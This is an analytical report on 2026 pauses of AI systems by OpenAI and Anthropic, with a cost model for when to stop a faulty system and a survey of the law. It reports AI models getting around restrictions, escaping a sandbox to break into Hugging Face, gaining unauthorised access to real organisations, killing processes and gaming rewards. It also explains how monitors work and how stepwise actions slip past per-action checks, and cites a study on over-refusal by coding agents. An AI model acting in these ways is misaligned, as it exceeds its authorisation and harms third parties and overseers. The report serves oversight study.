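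To be useful on 12 June, the scale would also have needed a quick, trusted test. Scoring capability gain requires giving the same task to other models, and the government had little reason to take Anthropic's word for the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests such models and could have run the comparison. It would have needed the Amazon report and perhaps a day or two, but Anthropic had only 90 minutes.

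## OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses of internal systems in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused internal systems in 2026 after models took actions that nobody had authorised. AI companies run internal models for research, testing and training, and can stop them without cutting off customers. By contrast, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model that evening. The harmless work that an internal pause stops is mostly the company's own research, which it can usually do later. In August OpenAI also removed some outside researchers' access to a security tool, and those researchers fared much worse than OpenAI's own staff.

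### The long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was letting staff use it on a limited scale. When a restriction kept the model from its goal, it often looked for a way around, where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI's tests had not caught this, so the company paused access, as it explained on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

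OpenAI used the pause to turn the failures into new tests, and found that when the model did better on them, it also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which earlier versions had been worse at, and made it easier for staff to see what the model was doing.

The largest change was to monitoring. Older safeguards checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking permission for sensitive ones. But over several days, a model can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. The new monitor reviews the whole sequence, and if it detects an attempt to get past a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user. The user can let the work continue if they decide the alarm was false, so a false alarm interrupts the work briefly instead of ending it.

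This depends on the user judging the alarm correctly, and someone who wants a job finished may dismiss it too easily. Anthropic had this problem with alerts about faulty training tasks. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer.

To decide whether to give staff access to the model again, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its own environment. The mild result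 was partly luck, because the command failed only by timing out, though the damage would probably have been contained.

OpenAI did not say how many replays it ran, and a small set can't rule out serious misses. If the company had replayed 20 serious cases and caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so some replays may not have tested the safeguards. Replays also can only test for faults that someone has already found.

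OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before its July report and had seen no serious circumvention since. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards strict and was adjusting them to interrupt harmless work less often, much as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

### OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July, one day after publishing that report, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking skills had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company had focused its monitoring on staff's use of its best models and on its main training runs, and did not watch every run in which a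 model could use tools.

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This was a coarse measure because it stopped work based on what a model could do, whether or not the model had done anything wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed the pause. Engineers restored a more limited and secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", then went through the remaining workloads one by one. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

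For riskier work, the new rules require stronger sandboxes and enough separation that a single break-in doesn't give a model internet access. OpenAI also removed shared services that a model might exploit and began using its own models to attack the defences continuously.

OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced all this on 18 August. OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended, and it had not said when the large run would start, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

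### The "Critical" rating

The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, has a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on their own. After tests on 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point until it had worked out further safeguards.

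The rating probably did not cause the two-week pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause began by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Earlier signs of Astra's abilities may have influenced the decision, but the break-in was the more immediate reason.

The rating had a clearer effect on work with Astra itself. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all of that work and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the rules, with safety research first in the queue. Putting safety research first limited one of the main drawbacks of an internal pause, which is that it also stops experiments that might make the model safer.

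The rating delayed Astra's public release only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI said it would release the model soon but limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

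### What the monitoring and the pause cost

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but in OpenAI's account people have to carry it out. The rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, which seems right for internal work, because a false alarm wastes some computing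 time, while missing a real one could lead to another break-in. Still, the two 30-minute periods could leave a capable agent running for an hour, which is a long time.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it watches. If the models use 100 units, the monitors need about 20 more, or a sixth of the combined total. eWeek compares this to giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is an exaggeration unless everything on the cluster needs watching. The overall burden depends on how much does:

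Monitoring cost = share of computing that needs watching × 20%

If 30% of OpenAI's computing needed monitoring, the monitors would add 6% to its total computing. The company has not disclosed the actual share that needs monitoring, according to The Next Web, but it has said it won't pass the cost on to customers.

The cost of the pause itself is even less clear. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, a separate expense, probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, Forlini reports. An estimate for the pause would have to include idle staff and machines as well as delayed results. Customers may also eventually wait longer for better models. Sam Altman expected the pause to affect later releases rather than the next ones.

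### What critics thought the pause left out

The pause covered a small part of OpenAI's work. Product development, most deployment and most research continued, according to eWeek, which collected outside reactions from The Verge. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, argued that a company that slows down alone risks losing its place to Anthropic, so a pause has to cover the whole industry. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is sincere about pausing, and called for independent validation.

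Both objections are reasonable, but they concern different things. A pause by one company does little to slow the development of dangerous abilities across the industry, but it can keep that company's own models from breaking into other people's systems while engineers repair the sandboxes. OpenAI could do that without Anthropic's cooperation. Adam Gleave, head of the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures, if OpenAI implemented them well, were "probably enough" to stop current agents from causing harm, but he was less sure they would be enough for more capable ones.

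Hobbhahn's point is harder to answer, because the outside reviews OpenAI had requested would not confirm which training runs had stopped, or that the restarted ones were ready. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved, and the security company CrowdStrike to help review the incident.

### The security researchers who lost access

OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Daybreak programme removes many of these filters for approved professionals so that they can search for security flaws. Access is limited to an allowlist, and in August OpenAI removed some people from the Daybreak Blue tier.

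In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, users said they lost access to the programme around 19 August. One had been approved only eight days earlier, and another had used the programme for more than a month. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again. On its help page, OpenAI called the problem "our error" and said it had affected individual accounts. It did not say how many accounts were affected or when access would be restored.

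Several users wrote that the new check rejected them, and some could no longer start it after three attempts. A support agent told one user that the company could not restore the earlier approval. People who got back in easily had little reason to post, so the thread does not show how common these failures were. In late November OpenAI still directed affected users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. By then, anyone who had failed the new check had been without access for more than three months.

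OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access". This suggests that the fault may have let in people who did not qualify, and that OpenAI removed them deliberately. That would also explain why some failed the second check. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that all the affected researchers were outside the United States and Europe. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though its November help page says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

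If this reading is right, OpenAI had some reason to act quickly, because the programme gives its users more help with hacking techniques than the public gets. But it could have told users before their access ended, or restored qualified people as soon as they passed a manual review. Engineers worked through OpenAI researchers' paused workloads one by one, while the Daybreak users had to start again.

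### Anthropic's pauses from February to August

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in led Anthropic to begin a search on 23 July for similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in total, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

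Share of reviewed runs with unauthorised access = 6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004%, or one in 23,500

Anthropic stopped every cybersecurity test before it knew how few runs had gone wrong. The pause looks extremely imprecise given that number, but Anthropic could run the tests again later, and nobody outside the company lost a service. The six bad runs, by contrast, exposed data and passwords belonging to organisations that had never agreed to take part.

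Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, both internal and those run by outside partners, were running again by 31 August. In the meantime, the company had built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, so it can act much faster than OpenAI's 30-minute procedure. Anthropic also moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes.

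Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending manual review or a better classifier. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had publicly argued in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models. Part of its training was probably on hold at the time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping altogether.

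Anthropic had used similar measures before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began to game its rewards. The rollback had little downside because the fault was recent, as with OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it checked them. It found problems in more than 10%, a rate high enough to easily justify checking every environment, and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairs.

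### No live internet in Anthropic's evaluations

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more incidents. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on what it could fetch or read. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July.

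Anthropic nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). After the July incidents, it had already made "no internet access" the default for cybersecurity tests, and in October it extended this to all evaluations. The October measure covered more tests than the July stop but was less restrictive, since tests that did not need the live web could continue.

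It is unclear which tests Anthropic lost, or whether it had restored access by early December. Engineers can run some of the lost tests on copies of websites, where they can safely check whether Claude will submit a form it shouldn't. Copies are less useful for testing how Claude responds to a real site's unexpected errors, payment demands or security checks. Claude's customers encounter these every day, so if a company stops testing on the live web, its customers may be the ones who discover the next fault. OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in July, concluding that limited real use reveals behaviour that tests miss.

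Anthropic's choice still seems sensible as a temporary measure. The website owners had not agreed to be part of a test, and in Anthropic's evaluations a research result was often the only benefit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately connected those runs to the internet and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does show that cutting the connection can prevent a good deal of harm in this kind of test.

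The October suspension applied only to evaluations, but some of the incidents had happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work.

### Conditions for resuming

| What the company stopped | Condition for resuming | When it published the condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | New safeguards miss only minor faults in replays | After access returned |
| OpenAI's runs with code or internet tools | Each workload meets new security rules | While some were still paused |
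| OpenAI's largest training run | Smaller runs give more evidence of good behaviour | During the pause |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Real-time blocking and stronger isolation | After the tests resumed |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Manual review or a better classifier | While some were still paused |
| Anthropic's live internet access in evaluations | The company can guarantee control of its agents | Around the time of the suspension |

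The last condition, reported in Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), is the hardest to meet if Anthropic takes it literally, since no test can guarantee how an agent will behave. The condition for OpenAI's largest run is too easy to meet, because the company did not say how much evidence would be enough and could restart the run whenever it decided it was ready.

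Of these conditions, only those for OpenAI's training seem to have had any basis in a previously published rule. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research group, thought the August pause broadly fitted the Preparedness Framework, under which development continues once safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable. It was also rewriting the framework during the pause, because much of the text dated from 2023, so it could change the standard before its largest training run had to meet it.

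Guidelight AI Standards grades companies' published plans for containing a model that has escaped control. It gave OpenAI three out of five, the highest score among the five companies it graded. According to Scott, it ranked Anthropic and Meta last, apparently before Anthropic described its own pauses on 31 August. OpenAI earned its score mainly by pausing work and explaining how it did so.

Companies have some reason to say little in advance. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company could face a claim of deceptive marketing if it broke a very specific promise. Engineers also cannot specify the repair for a fault they have not yet found. For example, OpenAI could not have promised to replay incidents that had not yet happened.

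A company can publish who will decide, what kind of evidence they will need and what stays off until they have it. Anthropic set similar conditions in the spring but did not publish them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave each team strict criteria to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer, but outsiders cannot tell how demanding the criteria were or whether any team went back early.

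## When a coarse measure beats a targeted fix

When a system misbehaves, its operator can leave it running until engineers have a targeted fix, or impose a coarse measure now and lift it once the fix is ready. The choice depends mainly on how much harm the fault does, how much harmless use the measure blocks, and how long the fix will take.

### The basic rule

Let:

- H = the harm the fault does per hour
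- s = the share of that harm the coarse measure stops
- B = the harmless use the measure stops per hour
- T = the hours until a targeted fix is ready
- F = the one-off cost of stopping and restarting, such as ruined jobs and engineers' time

H, B and F have to be in the same units, so the operator must first decide how many lost harmless answers are as bad as one harmful answer.

Cost of waiting for the fix = TH

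Cost of acting coarsely first = T(1 − s)H + TB + F

Acting coarsely first wins when it costs less than waiting, which simplifies to:

T(sH − B) > F

Suppose H = 100, s = 0.95, B = 20 and F = 300. Each hour, the coarse measure prevents 95 units of harm and stops 20 units of harmless use, a net gain of 75. After four hours, the total gain equals the 300 units lost by stopping and restarting.

| Time until the fix | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting coarsely first |
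|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 200 | 350 |
| 4 hours | 400 | 400 |
| 12 hours | 1,200 | 600 |

If the fault does less than about 21 units of harm per hour, the coarse measure does more harm by blocking harmless use than it prevents, however long the targeted fix takes.

To use this rule, the operator only needs to know roughly how long a fix will take, not what caused the fault. Engineers who don't know the cause are unlikely to fix the fault within four hours, so the coarse measure is usually better in that case.

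### Comparison with a quick partial patch

The operator can often also patch part of the problem immediately. Suppose a patch stops 60% of the harm and blocks only 2 units of harmless use per hour.

Hourly cost with the patch = 0.4H + 2

Hourly cost with the coarse measure = 0.05H + 20

The coarse measure is better per hour only when 0.35H exceeds 18, which means H must be above about 51. At H = 100 it still beats the patch, but by 17 units an hour, compared with 75 when the only alternative was to wait. If installing the patch causes no loss, the coarse measure needs almost 18 hours to make up its one-off loss, compared with four hours when the alternative was waiting.

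An operator knows in advance that a shutdown will stop nearly all the harm, but has to guess how well a new patch will work. If the patch stops only 30% of the harm, the shutdown is better per hour whenever H exceeds about 28.

An operator can also apply a targeted fix first and a coarse measure soon after. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, which reduced the harm while the company prepared the rollback it began the next day. In January 2026, xAI also started with a partial fix, putting Grok's image editor behind a paywall, but it did nothing more for six days. So many people were misusing the editor that even a large reduction in misuse left a great deal of harm.

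### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats all harm and all lost use as permanent. People can often make up lost use later, as Anthropic did when it reran its paused security tests. If users can postpone three-quarters of the affected work without loss, B falls from 20 to 5. But some harm can't be undone, such as when a woman's altered photo has spread across the internet and she can't recall every copy.

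For a catastrophe, H is the chance of the event in any hour multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a biological attack would do a billion units of harm. If the chance is one in a million per hour, H is 1,000, and a coarse measure that does 20 units of harm an hour is clearly worthwhile. If the chance is one in a billion, H is 1 and the measure is a mistake. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell the two cases apart.

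With more ordinary faults, the operator may be able to find out how serious the problem is. Suppose a fault has an 80% chance of being mild (H = 10) and a 20% chance of being severe (H = 460), so the expected H is 100. Engineers need two hours to find out which it is and ten hours to fix it. The table shows the gain compared with leaving the system running until the fix.

| Choice | If mild | If severe | Average |
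|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, restart after two hours if the fault is mild | −321 | 3,870 | 517 |
| Investigate for two hours, then stop only if it is severe | 0 | 3,036 | 607 |

Investigating first is better here because an unnecessary stop causes a loss of 300 units, not counting the lost use. Stopping at once would be better if the loss from stopping and restarting were less than about 188 units. An operator that can reverse a measure with little loss therefore has more reason to act before it understands the problem.

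B and H also change over time. Customers may cope with a few hours without a service, then miss deadlines and start moving to competitors. If B starts at 20 and rises by 2 units every hour, it overtakes the 95 units of prevented harm after 37.5 hours, and the operator should then lift the measure even without a fix. B can also fall as people adapt, as many Italian programmers seem to have done within days of losing ChatGPT. H can fall too, since a wrong answer about polling hours does much less harm after the election.

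A coarse measure may delay the fix, because engineers have less reason to hurry once the harm has stopped. Google blocked the gorilla label in 2015 and was still blocking it eight years later.

Finally, the rule adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. Meta's strictest setting in 2023 applied only to the Palestinian territories, and Claude Fable 5's biology block mainly affected biologists. Even if a measure does more good than harm overall, an operator should hesitate to impose the harm on the same small group repeatedly.

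### The cases compared

| Case | Speed of harm | Could it be undone? | Fault located? | Substitute | Duration | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, 2025 | Days | Partly | Only roughly | Previous version | Indefinite | None |
| Gorilla label, 2015 | Immediate but rare | No | Yes, probably training data | None in the app | At least 8 years | None |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Immediate | Partly | Yes | Other image tools | About 6 months | None |
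| Gemini's election answers, from 2023 | Fast near a vote | Not after the vote | Only the type of error | Google Search | 10 months to just over 2 years | 98% of ordinary election prompts blocked |
| Grok's public replies, July 2025 | Hours | Partly | Not at first | Private chats with Grok | Unclear | None |
| Grok's image editor, January 2026 | At least 160,000 sexualised images a day | No | Yes, the editor | Other image tools | Never fully switched off | A shutdown would have stopped 147,000 other images a day |
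| YouTube's automated removals, 2020 | Days | Partly | No fault, too few reviewers | None | About 6 months | At least 161,000 wrongful removals in one quarter |
| Meta's lower thresholds, 2023 | Hours | Partly | No fault, a surge in abuse | None | 2 months to over a year | None |
| Fable 5's biology block, 2026 | Unknown | No | No incident | Claude Opus | 59 days | All 15 school biology questions blocked in one test |
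| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Slow | Partly | Yes, privacy failings | Other tools, or a VPN | 4 weeks | Analysts 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast |
| Fable 5 suspension, 2026 | Unknown | No | Yes, one jailbreak | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nearly 3 weeks | None |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal pauses, 2026 | Hours | No | Partly | Little needed, since most work could wait | Weeks | No figure published |

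The rule fits the GPT-4o rollback, the suspension of Grok's public replies in July 2025 and the internal pauses well. In each case the operator faced a problem it could not fix quickly, and B was small. ChatGPT users got back a version they knew, Grok's users could still chat in private, and researchers could do most of their work later. Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people also fits, because the feature was too new for many users to rely on it.

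Under the rule, xAI clearly should have switched off Grok's image editor, because it knew that feature was responsible and had no filter ready.

YouTube and Meta had no fault to repair. YouTube had to wait for its reviewers to return, and Meta for abuse to subside. Changing a threshold takes little work, so the rule reduces to whether sH exceeds B. In the earlier made-up example, lowering Meta's threshold from 40% to 25% hid another 960 rule-breaking comments and 2,040 harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if the average rule-breaking comment does more than 2.1 times as much harm as hiding a harmless one. A threat of violence easily meets that standard, but a mild insult may not. YouTube was therefore right to be strictest about child safety and violent extremism.

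Nobody can use the rule to tell whether Fable 5's biology block was justified, because H is unknown. The rule also leaves out Anthropic's main alternative, which was to delay the launch. But the fallback kept B low for people who used the apps, so the block didn't have to prevent as much harm to be worthwhile.

Google's longest blocks fit the rule less well. The rule supports removing the gorilla label while a fix is on its way, but it does not explain a block that continues after any visible work on a fix has ended. The election block also covered the result of the 2020 presidential election, where the facts were settled and H was close to zero from the start.

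If Anthropic's evidence is right, attackers could get the same help from other models, so the suspension of Fable 5 prevented almost none of the reported harm and fails the test. When s is near zero, sH − B is negative, and the suspension is not justified however long the fix takes.

Italy's order also prevented little of the harm it targeted, because OpenAI had already trained its models on people's data. But it forced the company to add age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The rule doesn't account for this bargaining power, which may be the main reason a regulator stops a service.

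### Broad rules written after a failure

After an emergency, the operator still has to decide how broad its permanent safeguard should be. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of writing safety rules for coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and run commands. The researchers put the rules in the agent's system prompt and limited each set to 10,000 characters.

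A language model wrote both kinds of rules before the agents were deployed. For one kind, it listed specific warning signs from the text of known attacks, such as a command that deletes files or the location of a password file. For the other, it studied cases in which an unprotected agent had gone along with an attack and identified why the attack worked. One such rule might be that a user who claims to have an administrator's permission could be lying.

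Wu and colleagues then gave six models 731 ordinary programming tasks and counted how many each refused on safety grounds.

| Source of the rules | Average refusal rate across the models | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of known attacks | 0.11–0.14% | 0.68% |
| Recorded failures | Up to 1.49% | 16.3% |

The 16.3% comes from one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, with rules for one group of related attacks. The model refused about 119 of the 731 harmless tasks under those rules, but only two under attack-based rules for the same group.

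Ordinary tasks seldom contain the exact commands used in an attack, but they often share its more general features. A programmer repairing a login page, for example, may well mention an administrator's permission. An operator that writes a rule after an incident can end up blocking honest requests, because whatever made the harmful request look convincing probably appears in many of them too.

The extra refusals did not reliably improve safety. When each set of rules covered a single type of attack, failure-based rules lowered the average share of successful attacks from 14.5% to 10.1%. When sets covered several types, their small advantage came entirely from one model, GPT-oss-120B, and without it the attack-based rules did slightly better. The 1.49% average also came from sets covering several types, so the rules that refused harmless work most often had no consistent advantage against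 attacks.

The same experiments suggest that a narrow rule works much better against a known threat, but a broad one gives some protection against a threat the operator has not yet identified. On the model DeepSeek V3.2, attacks succeeded 79% of the time without any defence. Attack-based rules for the right type of attack cut this to 6%, while rules covering every type cut it only to 34%, because the 10,000-character limit left less room for detail on each. When the team left one type out while writing the broad rules and then tested them on it, attacks succeeded 44% of the time, still far below 79%.

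Refusal rates may miss some of the damage to harmless work. With the broad failure-based rules, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the attacks, but 92.5% of its attempts to carry them out failed. The rules may also have made it fail at ordinary tasks without refusing them, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

### Why operators stop too much or too late

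Operators may not count every cost in the rule. A harmful answer can lead to a screenshot, a news story and a lawsuit, while a user who gives up on a blocked feature usually leaves no trace. By this argument, operators will block too much.

The opposing argument is that operators act too late because stopping costs them money. O'Brien and colleagues list lost income, customers leaving for competitors, damage to reputation when other businesses' products break, and possible lawsuits if the company's contracts do not allow the interruption. A cautious company also bears these losses alone while less careful rivals gain customers. It may doubt that stopping will achieve much if a freely downloadable model will soon have the same abilities.

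A company under pressure may also deny that anything is wrong. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial protects a company's reputation but blocks or delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need, so it can prolong people's exposure to harm. Grok is not a clear example of this. Elon Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors on the same day that xAI tightened the editor, so his denial could not have caused the earlier delay.

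The table continues the example with s = 0.95 and B = 20. It gives the level of harm at which each of three made-up operators would act, ignoring the one-off cost.

| Operator | What it counts | Acts when H exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | All the harm and all the lost use | 21 |
| Worried about publicity | All the harm and a quarter of the lost use | 5 |
| Worried about revenue | A fifth of the harm, and lost revenue worth 30 units an hour | 158 |

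The operator worried about publicity blocks too much when H is between 5 and 21. The one worried about revenue leaves a harmful system running when H is between 21 and 158.

The documented cases give some support to both arguments, and they seem to differ in how much the feature was worth to the company. Google earned little from labelling gorillas or telling people who had won an election, and it kept both blocked for a long time. Grok's image editor coincided with record engagement on X, and xAI was slow to restrict it. OpenAI found that users liked its flattering GPT-4o update and released it despite testers' doubts, but withdrew it within days.

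xAI's two emergencies are especially useful because they involve the same company and the same chatbot. It silenced Grok's public account within 16 hours of the faulty code going live in July 2025, but left the image editor running for days in January 2026. The antisemitic posts embarrassed xAI without bringing it any obvious benefit. However, the editor also had fans who would have complained about losing it, so revenue may not be the whole explanation.

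OpenAI's training pause fits the revenue argument less well, because the company accepted what it called great cost and delay. But it kept selling its existing products during the pause, so the pause threatened future income more than current income.

Incentives can also change. Meta hid more harmless posts during the war in 2023, then tried to hide fewer in 2025, when it was under pressure over wrongful removals.

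An operator may make both mistakes in the same incident, stopping a feature too late and then restarting it too late. It has a reason to delay the stop because it earns the revenue while other people suffer much of the harm. Once the feature is off, users bear most of the lost use, and the operator has a reason to delay the restart because the public will blame it for any repeat. These dozen cases cannot show how common either mistake is, because most became known through public controversy. A company that quickly fixed a problem before anyone noticed would not appear among them.

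### Making coarse measures cheaper

A good substitute reduces B. If it preserves 90% of the blocked service's value, B drops from 20 to 2 in the example. The coarse measure then becomes worthwhile after 3.2 hours instead of four. It also does better per hour than the partial patch at any level of harm, because both now lose 2 units of harmless use and the coarse measure stops more of the harm. The operator must still check that the substitute is safe. Anthropic sent some blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same weaknesses according to Anthropic's own tests.

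If the operator prepares it in advance, an allowlist can protect the users who would lose most. Anthropic took 11 weeks after Fable 5's launch to enrol its first biologists. An allowlist can also be unsafe, as in one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, where a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could hack their accounts and continue the attack from there.

Advance notice gives customers time to switch to a backup. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first, such as companies that run mental health or cybersecurity services, then other businesses and individual subscribers. In a fast-moving emergency, the operator may have to stop the system before giving notice, but can still tell people immediately what has stopped and what they can use instead.

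Refunds would make the operator bear more of the cost of lost use, which should discourage needless blocks but could also make the operator more reluctant to stop a dangerous system. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want companies to settle the terms before release and to include emergency exceptions in contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service. They also suggest that AI companies could share large losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. The fund would need rules to keep careless companies from relying on everyone else's contributions.

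Appeals restore individual posts or accounts and give the operator evidence about its mistakes. They work best when a person reviews them. If the operator has switched off a whole feature, there is no individual decision to reverse, but users can still report what they have lost and ask for an exception.

An expiry date forces the operator to decide again whether to keep the measure. For example, a block could end after 14 days unless a named executive renews it and explains why. If a repeat of the incident would do irreversible harm, the deadline should trigger an independent review instead of automatically restoring the feature. None of the operators in the table seems to have published an expiry date, and several measures that began as temporary lasted months or years.

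If an operator publishes its conditions for restarting a system, outsiders can judge whether it is restarting too early or too late. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors. They describe two practices from other industries. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can stop it. In drug and vaccine trials, a company pauses the trial after a worrying illness, an independent safety board investigates, and regulators review its advice on whether to resume. An AI company could combine these practices by letting many employees stop a system but requiring independent approval to restart it.

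### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to correct a faulty system. Article 20 covers companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a company has reason to think its system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and the organisations that use it. The EU has postponed these duties for most high-risk systems until December 2027.

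An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. But the Act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The Digital Services Act gives users a right to appeal when a platform removes their posts. It also forbids platforms from deciding those appeals by software alone, as Meta did when it first rejected the appeal over the hospital video from Gaza.

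California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for violations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). It does not require them to withdraw a faulty model. A stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

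New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks. They will also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the final version dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IRMI notes that an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state could therefore learn of some problems that never reach customers.

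Under either state's law, if a company wrote its conditions for stopping and restarting a model into its published framework, those conditions would have some legal force. The company could avoid that commitment by keeping the framework vague.

The proposed federal *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual accounts or types of use, and shut the system down. After certain serious incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

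| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | AI Kill Switch bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Enacted, with most of these duties postponed | In force | In force from January 2027 | In a House committee |
| Duty to correct or withdraw | Yes | No | No | If the government orders it |
| Substitute | No | No | No | Government must consider requiring one |
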